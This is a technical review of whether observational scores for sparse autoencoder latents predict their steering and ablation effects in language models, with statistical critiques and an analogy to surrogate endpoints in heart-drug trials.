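Arad and colleagues also conclude that input activations are poor predictors of good steering, but their evidence for this is less direct. Few latents had high scores of both kinds, and those that did often promoted words that merely accompany the listed ones. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" produced "lenses". High input scores also occurred mainly in early layers, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor steering was due to depth.

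### Choosing latents by observation and then steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering from latents selected mostly by observation. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they predicted the tag whenever the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired passed a threshold. They scored each pair by how well these predictions matched the users' tags, using an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) adjusted for how common the tag is. They discarded rare tags and latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

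The researchers then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and rated the texts by the AxBench method. On several forums, the latents came close to the published result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model using a small number of extra weights, but not to prompting the model. Performance fell only modestly when the researchers dropped the output-score filter, the only step that involved an intervention on each latent. Better labels don't explain the whole gain, because the pipeline's latents steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both groups kept their original published labels, and even without the output score.

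Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, but they used interventions to tune their selection rule's two most sensitive settings, choosing values that gave better steering at layer 32 on seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning, so the results there are the cleaner test.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results conflict less with those of Arad and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies use different scores. A latent does well on the Stack Exchange score if it fires throughout posts on a topic, whereas the input score favours a latent that recognises particular words. A latent that follows a topic might well influence the words that come next more strongly, although neither study tests this. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered only with the best 50 pairs, so their result doesn't show that the score would rank ordinary latents correctly.

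In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose latents. An agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and had to find the latent that best represented it among the 131,072 in one layer of the same Gemma model. It could write its own test texts and see which latents fired, but it could not try steering before submitting its choice. Ten agents each made three attempts at each of 20 concepts.

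The benchmark measures separation on text as 100 × max(0, 2·AUROC − 1). AUROC is the probability that a text expressing the concept activates the latent more strongly than a control text, so perfect separation gives 100 and chance gives 0. For steering, a language model rates how strongly the output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is this rating minus the higher of two control ratings, scaled to 100. One control uses no steering and the other steers in a random direction.

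The best agent average for separation was 92.91, close to the 98.92 of reference latents chosen by experts. The best average for steering was only 31.47, against 57.75 for the reference latents. The steering comparison is uneven, partly because some reference latents came from public steering presets, so people may already have chosen them for their effects. The researchers also kept the steering strength of the reference latents fixed but adjusted it for other latents to avoid garbled text.

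Agents with higher separation scores usually also had higher steering scores, even though the steering scores were low. Across the ten agents, the correlation between the published averages for the two measures works out to 0.88. This doesn't establish a link for individual latents, because an agent that searches well may find latents that score better on both measures.

The Portuguese task, which Tan and colleagues describe in detail, supports the same conclusion. The table's third measure, activation rank, compares a latent with the experts' latent by how prominently each fires on Portuguese text relative to the rest of the dictionary. A score of 100 means the two are equally prominent.

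| Who chose the latent | Separation | Activation rank | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, and the agent Kimi K3 | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 4.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that many latents separate texts almost perfectly but few steer reliably. That may be true across the 20 tasks, but in the Portuguese task the latents that separated the language well also steered well. Three other agents chose latents that had no steering effect on the six prompts the paper examines closely. Those latents had also failed to activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage and had activated on an English warranty statement, so a careful observer could have rejected them without steering. Activation rank was the misleading score in this task, since the latent chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol activated weakly but steered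 slightly better than the experts' choice.

### Ablating latents

With synthetic data, a researcher can check a latent against a known answer. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 input features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature's true direction to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same or opposite directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery. This score requires no intervention, but it does require the true directions, which nobody has for a real language model.

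For the causal test, Bal activated one feature at a time and set its matched latent to zero. The *ablation specificity* is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. Cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity had a correlation of 0.859 in a good SAE, which recovered all 22 features, and 0.471 in a deliberately degraded SAE, which recovered 18. Cosine similarity was therefore a weaker predictor of specificity in the degraded SAE, the kind a developer might use it to detect.

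These correlations leave out the worst failures, because Bal calculated them only over latents that fired. Two of the 22 recovered features in the good SAE, and three of the 18 in the degraded one, were matched to latents that never fired when the feature was present. Ablating these latents does nothing, yet all five had cosines above 0.98. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar, but that figure is 17 of all 22 matches in an earlier run, not just those that passed. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the bar.

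All five failures had the same cause. The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along a single line, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so it fired for one feature in the pair and never for the other. In one pair, ablation specificity was 535 for the first feature and exactly zero for the second.

But the latent could still steer the second feature. When Bal forced the latent's activation to a negative value, the feature's output rose, with a specificity of 310. For this latent and feature, the near-perfect cosine predicted the effect of steering but not of ablation.

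Bal almost missed this because the first version of the steering test always pushed the latent in the positive direction, even when the latent pointed the opposite way from the feature. In a test case, the push drove the output below zero, and the network's final step sets negative values to zero, so a real effect was measured as exactly 0.0. A score may therefore seem to predict nothing because the intervention is flawed.

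Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched features never fired, leaving too few to estimate a rate.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran ablations on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on one layer and found latents that fire strongly when a particular name is the answer and weakly when the same name is the giver.

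Each of the ten most selective latents perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts that did not contain the name (AUROC 1.00). Ablation had modest effects, reducing the model's preference for the right name by between 0.30 and 1.16 logits (the units of a model's token scores before conversion to probabilities), compared with a normal preference of about 3.7. Detection accuracy could not have ranked these latents by causal effect, because all ten had the maximum score.

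Munigety also compared the effects with a selectivity ratio, the average activation when the name is the answer divided by the average when it is the giver. The correlation was −0.56, which Munigety takes as evidence that the most striking latents may be the wrong ones to watch. Ten latents are too few to support much of a conclusion, since a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11. The rank correlation calculated from the same ten values is −0.41. The −0.56 figure depends heavily on the three largest ratios, from 80 to 321, and the latent with the smallest ratio had one of the smaller effects, contrary to the negative correlation.

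Removing the 15 most selective latents together left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, which is plausible, but the test is weaker than it sounds because the latents mostly concern different names. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", removing the latents for Tom and Jane should hardly affect the model's answer.

The gap between detection and effect was clearest when Munigety rephrased the prompts in the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The average effect of ablating a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and from 0.85 to 0.08 for the name "Sid". An observational check would have missed this drop, because the latents still fired almost as strongly as before and separated the prompts perfectly.

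Munigety proposes a "selective-but-inert" regime for latents that fire selectively but have no effect when ablated. Each of the ten latents in the study had some effect, so this is a hypothesis about other cases.

### Why the results differ

A latent's depth in the network can account for some of the steering success that seems to come from its score. When Arad and colleagues restricted their test to later layers, average steering success rose from 0.5 or 0.6 to about 0.8. Filtering by output score within those layers raised it further, to between 1.1 and 1.4. In a comparison that pools all layers, both gains would appear to come from the score. The gain from depth makes sense because fewer computations separate a late edit from the output, so a latent's direction more directly indicates which tokens it will promote.

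Latents in later layers are not always easier to steer, however. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9B model, 2.7% of latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested.

**The size and kind of edit.** Because so many latents need a stronger push, a latent may appear useless in an experiment at one fixed strength when the push was just too weak. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each latent separately, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same one throughout. This may explain some of the difference between their results, in addition to any difference in the latents. Morcos and colleagues compared two kinds of edit in CIFAR-10 networks and found that setting feature maps to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, although the average might seem gentler.

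When an SAE has split a concept over several latents, more than one of them may steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents with directions close to a probe's direction steered about as well as the top latents in a statistical ranking, and that choosing by the ranking alone was suboptimal. This redundancy should hurt predictions of ablation effects more than predictions of steering effects. If five latents promote the word "Turkish", removing one leaves four in place, but adding any one of the five directions may still make the word more likely. A score that correctly identifies all five could therefore predict steering well but appear to fail when tested by ablating one latent at a time.

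Even for one latent and one edit, whether an observational score predicted the intervention's effect depends on what the researcher counts as success. In the real estate task of SAEScientist-Bench, Kimi K3 chose a latent that also fired on some advertisements unrelated to housing, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected it for a more selective one. The less selective latent put more real estate into the model's output, but the share of garbled texts rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. Selectivity was therefore a poor guide if success means only how strongly the concept came through, but a researcher who needed readable text would have reason to prefer the selective latent.

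## What a correlation between scores and effects shows

Many comparisons of scores and effects produce a single correlation coefficient. That coefficient depends on which networks or latents were compared and on how well both scores and effects were measured, so it can be low for a useful score or high for a useless one.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, published enough detail to separate some of these influences. They asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 30 SAEs on each of three open language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), covering five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

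They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and gave each latent two scores. For the automated interpretability score, a language model described the latent from 15 short windows of text, then predicted which of 14 new windows activated it. Four of these came from text where the latent was active and ten from random places. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the model classified correctly.

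For the steering score, they steered with the latent while the model responded to instructions, and a judge gave each response the three AxBench ratings, each from 0 to 2. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and five others to compute the score. They then averaged over the 100 latents to give each SAE one interpretability score and one steering score.

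### What a tau of 0.298 means

Wang and colleagues compared the two scores with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of SAEs. A pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. For the 90 SAEs, which form 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ranking the SAEs by interpretability therefore ordered about 65% of the pairs correctly, since (1 + 0.298)/2 = 0.649, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

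Tau is usually smaller than Pearson's r for the same data. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, r = sin(πτ/2), which gives 0.45 here. An SAE one standard deviation above average in interpretability would then, on average, be 0.45 standard deviations above average in steering. This is clearly better than guessing, but interpretability would explain only about 20% of the variance in steering scores, and using it would reduce the typical forecast error by about 11%.

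Wang and colleagues call the association relatively weak and conclude that interpretability is an insufficient proxy for steering performance. As a description of forecasts for single SAEs, that is fair. The pooled figure hides large differences between levels of sparsity, though:

| Active latents per token | τ | Pairs ordered correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
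| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs. The paper prints a "95% CI" of about −0.37 or −0.39 to 0.37 next to each tau. These must be permutation ranges rather than ordinary confidence intervals, because the one for the sparsest SAEs doesn't contain its own estimate of 0.54. They show where tau would fall 95% of the time if the scores were shuffled at random, so they centre on zero whatever the observed tau is. Only the sparsest group's tau falls outside its range, so the two negative values are not evidence that interpretability goes with worse steering in dense SAEs.

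The decline from the top of the table to the bottom is harder to dismiss, because a rough test for a straight-line trend puts it 2.9 standard errors from flat. The test treats the six groups as independent, but they aren't quite, since the same three models and five architectures appear in each. Still, the association probably weakens as SAEs become denser, so a developer with a very sparse SAE has more reason to trust the score than the pooled figure indicates.

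### Pooling different groups

A correlation over a mixed collection combines two relations, one inside the groups and one between the group averages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives the exact formula for Pearson's r:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between deviations from the group averages, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. The values η and η̂ give the share of each quantity's spread that lies between groups, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

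Suppose one of two groups of latents has both higher scores and larger effects on average, and η and η̂ are both 0.7. Within each group, r_w is −0.3, so higher scores go with smaller effects. The pooled correlation is still positive, at −0.3 × 0.51 + 0.49, or about 0.34. Someone who relied on it to choose high-scoring latents within one group would tend to pick those with smaller effects. With other numbers, pooling can hide a correlation present in every group or produce one that is absent from all of them. Network depth had a similar influence in the experiments on image networks and on steering described above.

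Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by calculating tau within groups of SAEs that share an architecture, a sparsity level or a model. They describe this as varying one design choice while holding the others fixed, but the group sizes show that each group fixes one choice and lets the other two vary. For example, the 18 SAEs with a given architecture come from all three models and all six sparsity levels.

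Because tau simply counts pairs, one can use the published coefficients to split the pooled value into pairs that share a property and pairs that don't:

| Property | τ among pairs that share it | τ among pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.33 (1,305 pairs) | 0.28 (2,700 pairs) |
| Architecture | 0.26 (765 pairs) | 0.31 (3,240 pairs) |
| Sparsity level | 0.17 (630 pairs) | 0.32 (3,375 pairs) |

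The correlation is slightly stronger within models than across them, so differences between the models did not create it. Sparsity matters more. Ranking SAEs by interpretability put about 58% of pairs with the same sparsity in the correct order, compared with 66% of pairs with different sparsity. The paper's interval for the average correlation within sparsity levels includes zero (−0.03 to 0.36).

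Sparsity could raise the interpretability score partly through the design of the test. If all latents fired equally often and at random, a given latent would be active somewhere in about 6% of random 21-token windows at 50 active latents per token, and in about 66% at 820. A window counts as active if the latent reaches just 1% of its peak there. So in the densest SAEs, most of the random windows would contain some activation, often a faint one, while the description is based mainly on text where the latent fires strongly. Real latents differ widely in how often they fire, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a sparse SAE gets an easier test. If sparse SAEs also steer better, for whatever reason, the two scores will correlate across the pool even if good descriptions don't contribute to better steering.

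The pooled correlation is relevant to a developer choosing among all 90 SAEs, who can use the score without knowing why it works. But it could mislead a developer who has already settled on a sparsity level and needs the correlation among SAEs at that level.

Wang and colleagues compared SAEs using averages over 100 latents each, so none of these figures describes individual latents. The developer with the language latent wants to know whether, within her SAE, latents with high scores steer better than latents with low scores. One SAE can have higher averages than another on both scores even if the two scores are unrelated inside each SAE. The sociologist W. S. Robinson warned in 1950 against drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups. Wang and colleagues draw such a conclusion when they write that more interpretable features generally steer better. A direct test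 would correlate the two scores across the 100 latents of each SAE, which requires no new experiments.

### Measurement noise

Random error in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between the things measured. The rest comes from noise that changes when the measurement is repeated.

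van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the reliability of automated interpretability scores by scoring the same latents several times and changing one step of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One of their scores, detection, resembles the score that Wang and colleagues used, because a language model must say which passages activate the latent.

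When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the wording of the description, the reliability of detection scores was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. For simulation scores, a language model predicts the activation on each token. Their estimated reliability across new samples was slightly below zero for both models, effectively none. For both scores, the ten best latents from two different samples overlapped about as much as two random lists would, or less.

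With a reliability of 0.18, a detection score would correlate at only √0.18 ≈ 0.42 with a perfectly measured effect, even if the true relation were perfect. With a reliability of 0.07, the limit is about 0.27. So if a study scores each latent once and finds a correlation of 0.3 between the scores and the latents' causal effects, the true relation could still be strong.

A developer who has to choose a latent now has only the noisy score, so 0.3 is the right figure for her. She can use the correction to judge whether it would be worth scoring each latent on many samples and averaging the results.

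Averages over whole SAEs should be more stable, and van der Ben and colleagues found that mean scores changed little between conditions that reshuffled the individual latents. But the true differences between SAEs can also be small. In their experiments, the choice of SAE architecture explained at most 11% of the variance in scores. If differences between SAEs make up 11% of the variance for single latents and everything else averages out, the mean of 100 latents has a reliability of 0.93. If they make up only 1%, the reliability is 0.50.

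The result from Wang and colleagues means very different things in these two cases. If both of their averages had a reliability of 0.93, the observed r of 0.45 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.48. If both had a reliability of 0.50, the true correlation would be 0.90, and an SAE's interpretability would predict its steering very well once both were measured accurately. Their SAEs differed in model and sparsity as well as architecture, so the second case probably overestimates the noise. Scoring a fresh sample of 100 latents from each SAE would show which case is closer.

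The steering scores are a likely source of noise. Before any selection of latents, they averaged between 0.133 and 0.171, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each response's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, which is at least 1 if all three ratings are at least 1 and zero otherwise. So at most 17% of the steered responses scored above zero, and each SAE's average depends on those few.

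### Shared descriptions

Errors that affect both measurements can create a correlation between them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two scores for each SAE come from the same 100 latents, so an unusual sample affects both. Both scores also depend on the same descriptions, because the steering judge reads the description that the interpretability test produced and rates whether the steered text contains that concept.

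Suppose steering with the language latent's direction makes a model name languages. Given the description "names of national languages", a language model can predict where the latent fires, and the steering judge recognises the concept in the steered text. If the model that wrote the description had seen unrepresentative examples and written "European geography" instead, the predictions would be worse. The steering judge would look for European geography in a text about Turkish and Japanese and give a lower rating. Both scores would fall although the latent and the edit were the same. If some SAEs have more latents with faulty descriptions than others, their average scores on the two measures will correlate for this reason alone.

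Psychologists call this problem common-method variance, and it can raise or lower a correlation. One description in the study is "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". It does little to help predict where a latent fires, but almost any technical sentence satisfies it. Vague descriptions like this could lower the interpretability score while raising the steering score, which would push the correlation down. The published results don't show whether the upward or downward effect was larger.

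The two scores may also come from the same judge. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate the steered texts, but don't name the model that wrote and tested the descriptions. If it was the same model or a closely related one, a tendency such as interpreting "related to" very broadly would affect both scores.

The shared description is acceptable for some purposes. A developer who searches a dictionary by description needs the steered text to match what she read, so a wrong description makes a latent less useful to her. But the shared description is a problem when someone takes the correlation as evidence that interpretable latents influence the model more strongly. Testing that claim requires a measure of the effect that doesn't depend on the description.

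### The correlation after choosing effective latents

Wang and colleagues have such a measure, which they call Δ Token Confidence. They give the model the neutral opening "From my experience," amplify one latent tenfold, and measure the change in the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They ranked latents by the size of this change, tried several subsets from the top of the ranking, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE.

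Average steering scores at least doubled, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing latents by the output score of Arad and colleagues gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. Choosing by the new measure therefore gave scores 30% higher on average. The paper reports 52.52%, which seems to be the gap between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents. Keeping the best of several subsets for each SAE also tends to overstate the benefit, because part of that subset's lead is luck.

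After this selection, the tau with interpretability was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. They write that interpretability is at best irrelevant for those latents and may even be a drawback.

A statistician would expect a correlation to shrink after selection for a dull reason called range restriction. If everyone in a sample has a large effect, there is less variation in effects left to predict. For selection on the effect, the correlation becomes

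r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the effects after selection divided by the standard deviation before. In a normal distribution, the top 10% have a standard deviation only 0.41 times that of the whole. Keeping the top 10% by effect therefore reduces a correlation of 0.45 to

0.45 × 0.41 / √(1 − 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.17) ≈ 0.20

The relation between score and effect has not changed. Selection on the score works in the same way, and Munigety's ten name latents are the extreme case because their detection scores are identical.

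However, range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the selection removed latents within each SAE and kept all 90 SAEs in the comparison. More importantly, Wang and colleagues changed the quantity they ranked SAEs by, from steering score in the first analysis to *gain* in the second. Gain is the percentage by which selection raised an SAE's steering score above its baseline, and that baseline is the steering score that correlated with interpretability in the first analysis.

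In a hypothetical example, selection raises the more interpretable of two SAEs from 0.20 to 0.38, a gain of 90%, and the less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20, a gain of 100%. The more interpretable SAE is better both before and after selection, but its percentage gain is smaller, so ranking the SAEs by interpretability puts the gains in the wrong order.

The reported figures even suggest that interpretability still went with better steering after selection. The selected score is the baseline multiplied by (1 + gain). On a logarithmic scale this is a sum, so

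cov(I, log selected) = cov(I, log baseline) + cov(I, log(1 + gain))

where I is interpretability and cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. Taking logarithms doesn't change a tau. Under the same assumption of normality, the two published taus correspond to correlations of 0.45 with the baseline and −0.11 with the gain. The sum is therefore positive unless the gains vary more than four times as much as the baselines on the logarithmic scale. That would be a surprisingly large difference, though the small subsets make the gains noisy. It would be simple to check by ranking the SAEs by their selected scores.

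Noise in the baseline lowers the correlation with gain further. The lower an SAE's baseline happens to be by chance, the more the SAE will seem to gain from selection. If that chance variation came from the sample of latents or their descriptions, it may have shifted the interpretability score in the same direction as the baseline.

Both analyses also used the same interpretability score, the average over the original 100 latents, including those the selection had discarded. Testing whether description quality matters among effective latents would require the scores of those latents alone. The second analysis supports a narrower conclusion, which the paper also states, that an SAE's interpretability does not predict how much the SAE will benefit from selection.

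### High scores from random networks

A correlation reflects the order of the scores but not their level. A developer may take a latent's score of 0.9 as a sign that the latent captures something the model has learned. Checking this inference requires a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing learned to capture.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before any training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the network.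 In a separate control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had different vectors.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

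A network with random weights can't complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and steering it changes its output without improving the answer. Many of its latents still scored as high as a trained model's latents, so a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

The result doesn't hold equally in all models. Heap and colleagues report that the random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer networks well.

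Many latents in the random networks fired on a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest", which may explain the high scores. Random weights transform the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn to recognise it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from early to late layers in trained models but stayed low in random ones. In random models, latents with a narrow spread tended to score higher. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

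This finding does not show whether the score ranks the latents of a trained model usefully. If every latent received the same undeserved bonus, the ranking and its tau would not change. But the bonus seems to go mainly to latents that recognise single tokens. It will weaken the correlation between score and steering if those latents steer worse than others, and strengthen it if they steer better. Arad and colleagues found that latents in early layers often promoted the words they fired on but steered poorly, which suggests that the bonus weakens the correlation. Heap and colleagues did not test steering, and they say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

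### Cropped snippets

The way a pipeline prepares its test texts can raise scores too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions and scores of latents. For 500 random latents in GPT-2 small, 91% of the activating examples were 17-token snippets with the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token carries a mark, without reading the description or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had done the original scoring reached 0.838. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples, so guessing gives 0.5.)

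The website had not stored the marks, so the study reconstructed them from the code. When it placed the marks on the inactive examples at random instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and the rule beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs. Counting the marks and ignoring their positions still gave an accuracy of 0.969.

A similar shortcut affects simulation scores, and the pooling formula shows how large the effect is. In 2023 OpenAI published simulation scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL, calculated on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. The first five texts were always the strongest, and predicting activity on every token in them gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4, which had the descriptions but didn't know the order of the texts, scored 0.160. The study's own scoring model, a commercial system called Jev, scored 0.197.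 About 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from telling active texts from inactive ones, and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within a text. A developer who wants to know exactly where a latent fires would therefore gain much less from using Jev than the difference in overall scores suggests.

A shortcut can exist without changing which latents score highest. The study tested for this change in 49 latents by having Jev score each one on the cropped snippets and on windows cut at random positions from ordinary web text. Under a criterion set in advance, the cropping would count as harmful if the snippet scores followed the crop more closely than they followed the scores on natural text. The study measured the crop's influence by calculating how well always guessing the middle token would predict each latent's activations.

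The snippet scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with this measure of the crop and 0.732 with the natural-text scores, so the hypothesis of harm failed. Adjusting for the crop only lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.732 to 0.710. The correlation of 0.512 may not reflect a shortcut either, because a latent that fires sharply on one token is both easy to predict from the crop and easy to describe.

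The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on natural text, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower. The natural windows were also longer and included more random text, so the crop may not account for the whole fall. A developer could still use either set of scores to rank latents, but shouldn't compare scores from different pipelines.

The two sets of scores agree far better than the repeated scores in the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues. One possible reason is that the cropping study kept the same description for each latent throughout. The study's evidence against harm is limited to one scorer and one SAE. The test was also not very sensitive, and in artificial data that mixed the influence of the crop with the natural-text scores, the criterion first detected harm when the crop had a weight of 60%.

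## Conditions under which a correlated measure can replace the effect

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks can take many years, so researchers would like to judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The outcome that matters to patients is called the true endpoint. In one landmark trial, the treatment improved the surrogate but increased deaths.

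### The heart-rhythm drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, in which a ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, which can be fatal. These beats were also associated with more deaths from heart disease, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives.

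The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, it compared two drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths on them than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped using them. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the two drugs as without them, but were more often fatal. A second trial continued with moricizine and ended early in 1992 because that drug was also causing more deaths.

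*Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives figures for both endpoints from a much smaller trial of a different heart-rhythm drug, lorcainide. Within six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died (19%), compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo (2%). Among patients with a heart recording in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias (8%), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo (38%). The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival.

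The comparison of arrhythmias left out everyone who had died or dropped out, including half of the lorcainide group. If those patients had the worst arrhythmias, the comparison made the drug look better at suppressing arrhythmias, the surrogate measure, than it was. Bal's correlation between cosine similarity and ablation specificity similarly left out the latents that never fired.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong sign

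One might think that extra beats failed as a surrogate because their correlation with death was too weak. But *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation isn't enough. The simplest case needs only six patients, with high values being good for both measures:

| Group | Surrogate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Treated | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 |

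The outcome equals the surrogate without treatment and the surrogate minus 3 with treatment. Within each group, the surrogate and the outcome have a correlation of 1, and a patient's outcome can be predicted without error from their group and surrogate. Yet the treatment raises the average surrogate from 5 to 6 and lowers the average outcome from 5 to 3.

The correlation describes how the surrogate and the outcome vary together among patients in the same group. To predict the treatment's effect on the outcome, a researcher also needs to know whether that relation is the same in both groups. Here a surrogate value of 5 goes with an outcome of 5 in one group and 2 in the other, so the relation differs.

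Whether a fall in cholesterol predicts fewer cardiac events depends on the drug that causes it. Statins lower both. Hormone replacement therapy after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, and doctors long assumed that it would protect the heart because people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. However, a randomised trial found that a combination of oestrogen and progestin *increased* the number of cardiac events.

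### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate deserves the name only if a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. He turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Let x be the treatment, S the history of a patient's surrogate up to time t, and λ the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at that time. A surrogate must satisfy

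λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The equality means that once we know a patient's surrogate history, the treatment gives no further information about risk. In the six-patient example, it would require the two groups to lie on the same line. The inequality means that the surrogate is related to risk. Prentice also excludes cases where a treatment changes the surrogate in several ways whose effects on average risk cancel exactly.

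If all of this holds, a treatment changes the true endpoint if and only if it changes the surrogate. Prentice required only this qualitative link because he thought a quantitative one would be much harder to apply. His criteria therefore don't determine the size of the effect, or even its direction.

For example, suppose that in both groups the outcome equals the surrogate, except that it cannot exceed 1. Untreated patients all have a surrogate of 1. Treatment lowers it to 0 in half of the patients and raises it to 2.2 in the others. The average surrogate rises from 1 to 1.1, but the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as Prentice requires, yet comparing the average surrogates would wrongly suggest that treatment raises the average outcome.

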